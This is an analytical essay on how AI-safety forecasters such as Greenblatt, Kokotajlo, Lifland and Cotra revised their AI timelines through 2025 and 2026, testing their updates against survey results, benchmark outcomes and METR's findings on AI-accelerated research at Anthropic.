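He then worked through what would have to happen by 2029. AI would first need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He gave that a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because the length of tasks AI could complete at that rate would have to double every 96 days. AI would then have to automate research engineering, which he expected to take about two more years, and after that the rest of AI research, which might take another 3 to 18 months. Faster AI-assisted research could shorten these gaps, but he thought most ways to finish before 2028 would require a large breakthrough.

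Bayes' rule shows how much weight he gave the year's evidence. His odds fell from 0.333 (a 25% chance) to 0.176 (a 15% chance), which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. He was treating the evidence as roughly half as likely if AI research is automated by 2029 as if it isn't. For example, he might have thought a year without a big jump had a 40% chance in the first case and a 75% chance in the second.

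Greenblatt was using several months of results, though a reader asked whether he had given one product too much weight. He moved his 2033 forecast by only five points because he had also become more confident during the year that steady, fast progress would continue.

By April 2026 he had reversed the change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his new probability for the end of 2028 as a bit below 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat them again. He also expected companies to train with much more computing power in 2026, mostly in pre-training, and to get large returns from it.

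Greenblatt's biggest error was underestimating AI on software tasks that a program can check easily and cheaply. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep revising its work until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the job. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now put it at around 20 times as long, and thought it could be more than 100.

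He based this view partly on his own tests. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years of work, and the agents appeared to complete three to 12 months' worth. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, limited mainly by their difficulty finding good ideas and choosing among them. He reported this as evidence against short timelines in the same post where he announced that his own timelines had shortened.

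According to a footnote in the post, the 30% is for "parity", the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, where losing the humans would slow the work by only about 5%, he gave perhaps 26%. The evidence of early 2025 had roughly halved his odds of full automation, and the evidence since August had roughly doubled them, returning them almost exactly to where they started.

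### A test of rational updating

A forecaster who goes from 25% to 15% and back to 26% might be responding sensibly to changing evidence or overreacting to each new model. A test published in 2021 by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin can help tell which. A rational forecaster should on average become more certain when they change their mind, so someone whose forecasts swing without getting closer to 0 or 1 is probably overreacting.

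They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero when the forecaster is sure. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked:

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To prove this, let p₀ be today's forecast and p₁ tomorrow's. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they would revise immediately. The average of p₁ must therefore equal p₀. The average squared change is then the average of p₁² minus p₀², which is also the average fall in p(1 − p).

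With the 30% figure, Greenblatt's movement is 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325. His uncertainty rose by 0.0225, from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. He moved a fair amount and ended up less certain, which looks like overreaction.

But a perfectly rational forecaster can easily produce such a path. Suppose a forecaster at 25% is waiting for news that will take them down to 15% with probability 0.6 or up to 40% with probability 0.4. The average of the new forecasts is 25%, as it should be, and expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.015. Neither of the two possible paths shows this equality by itself:

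| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, ending at 30% | 0.0325 | −0.0225 | 0.055 |
| Greenblatt, ending at 26% | 0.0221 | −0.0049 | 0.027 |
| Rational forecaster who gets bad news | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | −0.050 |
| Rational forecaster who gets good news | 0.0225 | −0.0525 | 0.075 |

Each revision adds (p₁ − p₀)(1 − 2p₀) to the difference, so when a forecast starts below 50%, a rise counts towards overreaction and a fall counts against it. Greenblatt's difference is positive because his last revision was a large rise, but one can't tell from a single rise whether the evidence justified it.

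In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project similarly said that uncertainty in its own forecasts should fall on average, or else the group is "messing something up", but that it could easily rise in any particular year. If timelines lengthen, for example, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

A proper test would need about 130 separate questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster who moved twice as much as the evidence justified, assuming revisions as large as in the example. The researcher would also have to record forecasts on dates fixed in advance, because choosing Greenblatt's path after noticing the reversal means choosing an unusual case, and run the same test on people who expected slow progress. The LEAP panel, which collects formal AI forecasts from experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records, could supply suitable data if it repeatedly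 asks its members the same questions.

Even this would miss a selection effect, which can keep a group's dates too early however sensibly its members revise them.

Kokotajlo may revise his forecasts too slowly, whether the evidence points to earlier or later AGI. His AGI median moved earlier four times from 2018 to 2022 and later four times from February 2025 to January 2026, and his forecasts moved earlier three times after that. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, 11 revisions would reverse direction two times or fewer only about 5% of the time. Such long runs suggest slow reactions because an observer who saw one revision could often guess the direction of the next. But the sample is tiny, he may only have stated the same view more precisely in January 2026, and the rule that revisions should be unpredictable holds exactly for probabilities but not for medians.

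### Safety advocates who stressed weak returns

Some safety advocates did more than revise their forecast dates. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* introduced many people to extinction risk, wrote a series of essays in 2025 on how little AI companies get for their money. One of them, "The Scaling Paradox", discusses the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a language model's error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power. Halving the error requires 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

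That October he was equally discouraging about the newer kinds of scaling. He estimated that companies would have to increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to match the improvement from letting a model reason for 100 times as long. The 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed him in an episode about "graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand". A movement that depended on the public believing in fast progress would have been unlikely to promote that episode.

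AI can keep improving despite poor returns as long as companies can keep multiplying their spending. His essays are therefore better evidence that safety advocates discuss inconvenient facts than that they expected a plateau.

Around the start of 2026, Rob Wiblin made a video explaining why people's AI timelines had lengthened. He now says it might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because the mood reversed as he was finishing the research. Experts had been telling interviewers that AI needed to become 100 times more reliable, or to learn continually on the job, before it could do significant work. As far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on those problems when Opus 4.5 arrived and programmers began handing it whole projects.

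Wiblin publicised the case for longer timelines just as it was getting weaker, which counts against the theory that safety advocates cling to short ones. The error also reflects poorly on his method, because he seems to have followed his colleagues' mood more closely than the measurements. By his own account, even the most pessimistic reading of the data had AI advancing as fast as ever in late 2025, and opinion about AI has swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. Someone who follows the mood when it is pessimistic will probably also follow it when it is optimistic.

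He was more careful when optimism returned. In July 2026 he looked for weaknesses in all the evidence of acceleration. Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model suggested a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time, but the company had selected cases where the staff had already gone wrong. In cases where the staff thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time, and other AI models did the judging.

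He also described two real businesses that the company Andon Labs had put under AI management. A café in Stockholm went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. A shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Wiblin called AI's difficulty with such messy work perhaps the only major negative update he had made about AI that year.

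Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, came to expect faster progress during 2025. He writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that early in the year he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between that trend and the older one. By the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland were still pushing their dates back in those months, so safety advocates evidently did not all interpret the supposed slowdown the same way.

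### The reaction to METR's report

The largest revision was towards earlier dates. It followed METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to three times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

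In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Five days after METR's report, he and all his co-authors expected this to happen in 2027. Their rough methods gave dates from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. They found possible reasons why their model had been wrong, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

A calculation by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report or see the redacted parts, helps explain the size of the revision. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software improvements are only one source of AI progress, alongside growth in computing power, so researchers would have to find them two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour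 has to speed up by the square of that figure, or between four and nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, so her estimate is at least consistent with theirs. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2. The two figures measure different things and cover partly different models, but the difference is too large to come from definitions alone, unless METR's estimate of the overall acceleration is very inaccurate.

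Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Tom Davidson of Forethought updated strongly towards shorter timelines, provided METR's report can be taken at face value (Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026)). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several more, including Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's interviews had done much to spread the pessimism of October 2025. Mowshowitz also found many people who remained sceptical.

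Critics could argue that safety forecasters accepted this evidence too readily. Anthropic's redactions hid most of METR's best evidence, and several methods behind the new dates relied on Anthropic's own data about how much its staff use AI. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. Lifland and his co-authors published in haste, which made errors more likely to remain.

Events in the months before the report are evidence against this criticism. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why so many people were surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The forecasters had apparently discounted the claims of a company with a stake in the matter, and changed their minds when an outside evaluator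 examined its records.

Greenblatt had also said in advance what would persuade him, which left him less room to reinterpret the evidence later. In April, Anthropic suggested that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if this were true, and he discussed what the company could have meant.

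### How independent the forecasters are

These forecasters know one another well. Kokotajlo revised his median in August 2025 after talking to Greenblatt. A year later, partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions, he chose a five-month doubling time for coding uplift instead of the 3.5 months he had calculated from Anthropic's survey. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. All of them rely heavily on METR.

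Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all lengthened their timelines in 2025, but this is not much stronger evidence of good judgement than if only one of them had done so.

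Deferring to colleagues made Kokotajlo's forecast later in both of his cases, but it made Lifland's earlier in 2024. The group gives some weight to researchers at AI companies who say that automated AI research is coming even sooner than the group thinks, although it notes that many other researchers disagree. The company researchers have inside knowledge, but they also own shares in their employers, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each influences what they say.

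The three August forecasts also differed too much to be explained by simple conformity. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. They run the same model at the same small organisation, yet Lifland still published a forecast that allows for a long delay, which suggests that nobody there has to support the early date.

Greenblatt's views seem less settled than his percentages imply. In the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), he placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers more closely and found he was nearer to Lifland. He calls his guesses unstable and says he moved towards longer timelines in the week before publishing his April post just from thinking about it more, so some of his movement reflects noise as well as evidence. He still publishes exact figures because he suspects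 they are very slightly better than rounded ones.

### Who did not revise

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt are unusual among people who warn about AI because forecasting is a large part of their work and they have reputations for admitting mistakes. They would damage those reputations by refusing to revise their forecasts. They aren't representative of campaigners, fundraisers or the staff of safety charities.

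The AI company Anthropic is the clearest example of an organisation that held to an early date. It had officially predicted that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2025, when Kokotajlo's median had reached 2030, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected Anthropic's forecast to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Anthropic has more to gain from an early date than Redwood does, and it was the one that kept its forecast. But it may also have had private evidence that its models were about to improve.

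Some of Anthropic's competitors may have been just as firm. According to the AI Futures Project's April update, some company researchers the group respects were "doubling down" on early dates in private as well as in public. If they had been exaggerating to attract investors, they would have had little reason to repeat the claims in private conversations with forecasters.

It is much harder to tell whether non-profits have refused to revise their forecasts, because few of them publish a probability with a date attached. PauseAI US had nothing to revise in 2025, since Holly Elmore argues for a pause without relying on a timeline. Other groups say AGI will arrive soon or within a few years, which they can repeat every year without contradicting themselves. Finding out whether they responded to the apparent slowdown would require comparing their grant applications and internal plans from early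 2025 with those from November 2025.

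## Whether safety-focused forecasts ran too fast

Forecasters can revise sensibly and still be wrong in the same direction every time. If a stake in fast progress distorts safety advocates' forecasts, AI should keep reaching milestones later than they predicted. Most of their dates for AGI are still in the future, so the test has to use shorter-term forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### The AI Digest survey

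Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that follows AI progress for a general audience, asked 421 people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI.

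Most respondents were early in their careers, and AI Digest found them mainly through X and its own newsletter. They share the outlook that critics attribute to a selection effect, though they aren't a representative sample of safety organisations' staff. If that outlook makes people expect too much of AI, their forecasts should have been too high.

Survey respondents made forecasts about five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. Respondents also forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

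| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the expected rise that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

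(Revenue is annualised, meaning one month's revenue times 12. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents didn't know about when they answered. Before o3, the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.)

The median forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. It was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. If forecasts were equally likely to err either way, at least five of seven results would exceed the median forecast about 23% of the time, so the survey doesn't show that respondents generally underestimate AI. But the results are hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards predicting fast progress.

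The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Respondents, who were supposedly inclined to exaggerate AI's importance, predicted about half the actual revenue, which is the figure AI companies' investors care about most. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an OpenAI figure from August 2024. With figures from the end of that year, the starting total would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most about $19 billion from the corrected start.

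Some of them made the opposite mistake about the public. They expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue during 2025, but few people named it when pollsters asked for the single most important problem. People who are very worried about AI may overestimate how soon others will share their concern.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Respondents had underestimated how much models would help people without expertise to make biological weapons. OpenAI decides these ratings itself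 and may raise them as a precaution, so they are a weaker test of the forecasts than benchmark scores.

AI Digest has opened a survey for 2026 too, but its results will have to wait for the year to end.

### Benchmark scores and AGI dates

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

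Even if one group's forecasts had clearly been more accurate, that would have revealed little about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a Mechanize co-founder who thinks AGI is decades away, disagree less about next year's scores than about what the scores mean. A person can expect AI to solve nearly every problem on SWE-bench Verified within two years and still think it will take another 20 to replace a programmer. RE-Bench problems are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas a researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code and often can't tell for weeks whether an idea was good.

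Suppose that benchmark scores like those of 2025 had a 40% chance if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Someone who started at 50% on AGI by 2030 should then move only to about 53%. To learn more, forecasters would have to find questions on which people who expect AGI by 2030 and people who don't would make sharply different predictions, and those questions mostly concern AI's effects outside the benchmarks.

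Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. The benchmark results fit his description, but the revenue doesn't, since it grew faster than a group with very short timelines expected.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made its predictions month by month, so readers can compare them with events as they happen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that AI had progressed through 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

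For each numerical prediction they calculated a multiplier, which is 1 if events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 if events moved half as fast. The simplest calculation divides the time the scenario allowed by the time events took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so the multiplier is about a third.

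The predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI's acceleration of AI research was well behind it, mainly because the authors had overestimated the acceleration at the outset. By the end of 2025, they thought it had reached about the level they had assumed for the beginning of the year.

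Lifland and Kokotajlo combined 15 such multipliers. Averaging within categories and then across them gives between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Treating every prediction equally gives 75% or 84%. They preferred the category method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than capability. Their choice made *AI 2027* look worse, which one wouldn't expect from authors protecting their reputation.

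They then used the result to stretch the scenario's timeline. Its takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, takes up all of 2027, or roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing by 0.65 moves this to months 32 to 51, or December 2027 to mid-2029. They expected the actual takeoff to come somewhat later, because companies can't keep increasing their computing power and staff at the recent rate.

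In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%. AI had sped up, but the change can't all be read as faster progress, because the group also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace.

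By its authors' account, then, the scenario ran too fast. But it was based on the year they considered most likely for AGI, and their medians were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so a takeoff that ended in mid-2029 would fall between them.

The story's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. The fictional company leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors estimate the real lead among American companies at two months at most. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects into a national effort, but in August the authors saw no sign of that. Like the survey's respondents, the authors greatly overestimated how many people would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

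Authors who grade their own work can be lenient without noticing, especially when many outcomes would fit descriptions like "impressive in theory" and "unreliable". *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more generous than the authors' own grading and put progress only about a month behind the scenario after roughly half a year. In a stricter test, people with long timelines would write down in 2025 what they would count as a success, and then do the grading themselves.

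### The criticism of the original model

Alongside the story, the authors published a mathematical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal criticized the model in detail. He mainly objected that very little data supported it, although its equations and simulations made it look rigorous.

Much of the dispute was about how the time horizon grows. In exponential growth, each doubling takes equally long. In the original model, the authors put a 45% chance on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They argued that someone who can manage a project lasting a hundred years needs few new skills to manage one lasting a thousand. titotal replied that the data didn't support such a curve and that the authors had picked its exact shape arbitrarily.

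The shape matters a lot. Suppose the horizon is one hour today, the next doubling will take six months, and a superhuman coder needs about 2,000 hours, or a working year. The horizon must then double 11 times.

| Each doubling takes | Time for the first four doublings | Time for all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 24 months | 66 months |
| 5% less time than the last | 22 months | 52 months |
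| 10% less | 21 months | 41 months |
| 15% less | 19 months | 33 months |

After four doublings the slowest and fastest curves are only five months apart, and the uncertainty in METR's measurements could hide much of that difference. By the end they are nearly three years apart. A forecaster can therefore choose a curve that fits the past well and get almost any date in that range.

titotal also found outright mistakes. A graph that the authors had shared on social media didn't represent what their model typically predicted. The text didn't make clear that they had adjusted some forecasts by judgement instead of taking them from the fitted curve, or that even their "exponential" case sped up once AI began to help with research. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted these points, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500. They also conceded that the corrections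 might move their median significantly, as they soon did for Lifland.

The updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, later than in the story, but still gave a 25 to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. The forecasters thought it was the best model available and challenged others to build a better one. A reader objected that being the least bad forecast is a poor defence for a model whose details the forecasters had tuned to fit their intuitions.

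Lifland's reply to this reader is unusually good evidence about motivated reasoning. He said he had tried not to tune the model to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that its many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning about this because readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether, and he wondered whether that reluctance was itself motivated reasoning. Someone deliberately exaggerating would be unlikely to raise that possibility in public, but his hesitation clearly shows an author weighing a caveat by its effect on readers.

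In August 2026 Lifland still thought his personal forecast of 2030 looked better than the model's date of December 2028. He had chosen a later date than the model's to allow for unknown errors. But three months later he and his colleagues expected AI to replace a company's researchers during 2027. If they are right, the model that titotal criticised for its early dates was too slow. That would not show that its method was sound, since a poorly supported curve can give a good date by luck.

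### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark and far too little revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts for the end of that year.

The longest time horizon METR had then reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours, in case the faster recent trend continued, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours. If she had relied entirely on a four-month doubling time, she would have forecast about 39 hours, close to the top of her range.

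Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval is wide, but the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it already felt "much too conservative". She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

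METR has since warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, so it may never be possible to score the 24-hour forecast properly. Her other numerical forecasts are easier to check. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. She also expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annualised $110 billion in December, about 3.6 times the level a year earlier. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue was growing at an annual rate of eight times early in 2026. If that rate lasted all year, the total would be over $240 billion.

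Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026 therefore erred in opposite directions, while she seems to have underestimated revenue both times. She had also put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2026. Several forecasters told her this was too high, including some who generally had shorter timelines than hers. In this case, social pressure within the field pushed towards forecasts of slower progress.

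Still, she wrote in January that most likely nothing too crazy would happen by the end of the year, partly to answer people who assume that anyone worried about AI expects disaster at any moment.

### METR's studies of programmers

METR has repeatedly published findings that make AI look less capable than its own best-known chart suggests. The most striking came from a randomised trial in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks that needed doing on large open-source projects they knew well. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose for themselves may save AI for the easiest jobs.

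Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%), according to a later update by METR (2026). In a report on a survey of AI users, METR (2026) notes that the programmers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which means they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial covered a small group of experts using early 2025 tools on work they knew unusually well, so it couldn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. But an organisation that existed to promote the idea of fast progress could easily have left such a result unpublished, or designed a study more likely to make AI look good.

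METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from late 2025, and the results implied that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. Some keen AI users stayed away, and METR may have lost other participants by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. To see how much this can matter, suppose AI makes half of 100 programmers 1.1 times as fast and the other half 1.6 times as fast, for an average of 1.35. If everyone in the first group joins the study but only ten people in the second do, the measured average falls to about 1.18.

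Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they spent on any one task. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. METR (2026) repeated in a progress report that the trial method had become unreliable. The problems with the method are real, and METR published the low figures along with its reasons for doubting them, though a critic could say that it found these problems only when the results were unwelcome.

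The survey of AI users instead separated speed from value. Speed is how much faster a person finishes a task, and value is how much more useful work gets done. If a programmer uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but nobody needed the chart, the speed-up is tenfold and the gain in value is close to zero. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, but they clearly weren't trying to exaggerate AI's value.

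METR has also explained why its time horizons may overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. METR (2026) points out that AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so models will tend to be best at the tasks a benchmark can use. Transformer observed that METR's original paper included a graph of the messier half of its tasks, on which no model at the time had a success rate above 30%. Far fewer people have seen that graph than the one showing time horizons rising.

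### Greenblatt on Anthropic's date

Safety-focused forecasters have also disputed the earliest official forecast from an AI company. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a 6% chance of coming true, in a Redwood Research post on what the forecast would mean in practice. He interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do almost all AI research without human help and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He wrote that the forecast will have failed if AI obviously can't do any of this by July 2027.

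His main reason was that the trends implied much slower progress. METR's trend implied a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic's timeline required AI to fully automate research engineering by then. He thought only a major breakthrough could make up the difference, and that such breakthroughs happen about once a decade.

Greenblatt also criticised Anthropic's earlier predictions. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought that hadn't happened, and that the share of code was a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's staff reported at the time that AI made them only 20 to 40% faster, although it probably wrote most of the code they kept. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has since tried to use the growth in Anthropic researchers' code to estimate how much more productive they are. He stresses that some of his colleagues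 disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic had published few milestones along the way, so Greenblatt worked backwards from its date to what the company ought to expect. Later estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers can be set beside his schedule:

| Time | Speed-up if Anthropic's forecast was on course | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.2 to 1.4, from Anthropic's staff |
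| Spring 2026 | 1.8 in March | 4 in April, from Anthropic's staff |
| Late summer 2026 | 5 in September | 2 in August, from Kokotajlo |
| Autumn 2026 | Above 5 | About 12, from Anthropic's staff |

Anthropic was ahead of a schedule that Greenblatt had considered wildly optimistic if its staff are right, and well behind it if Kokotajlo's estimate was right. METR's trial gives a reason to distrust the staff's figures, since its participants thought they were about 1.25 times as fast as without AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the staff's figures by 1.5 gives 2.7 in April and 8 in the autumn, which is still ahead of schedule. This is only a rough check, because nobody knows whether the error stays proportional as AI improves.

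Greenblatt was probably too sceptical about the pace of progress in 2026, but Anthropic's date still looks too early. METR understood in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude might lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year. Even on that fast projection, Anthropic would miss its date by months.

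### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the strongest evidence that recent safety-focused forecasts were too slow. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

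The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since, according to a chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty but not the choice of method.

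Most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and answers that a program or another model can check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's own caution that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

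METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The finding suits both METR, whose warnings it supports, and Anthropic, which was about to go public. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR had published the unwelcome result of its programmer trial the year before. METR's reports of fast progress deserve more trust because it also reports slow progress.

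Anthropic may have understated the pace of AI progress when reporting on risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated how quickly progress was accelerating. Anthropic had a reason to understate it, since admitting that it had crossed the threshold would have invited more scrutiny, though the company can also gain from fast progress when it talks to investors.

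The assessment also changes how accurate *AI 2027* looks. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI already speeds up AI progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months from now. In February they had listed this speed-up among the predictions that were furthest behind schedule. The speed-up drives the rest of the plot, so the scenario may have been too fast about 2025 and too slow about late 2026. But their calculation starts from METR's central estimate. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, and it guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, and the scenario would probably still be ahead of events.

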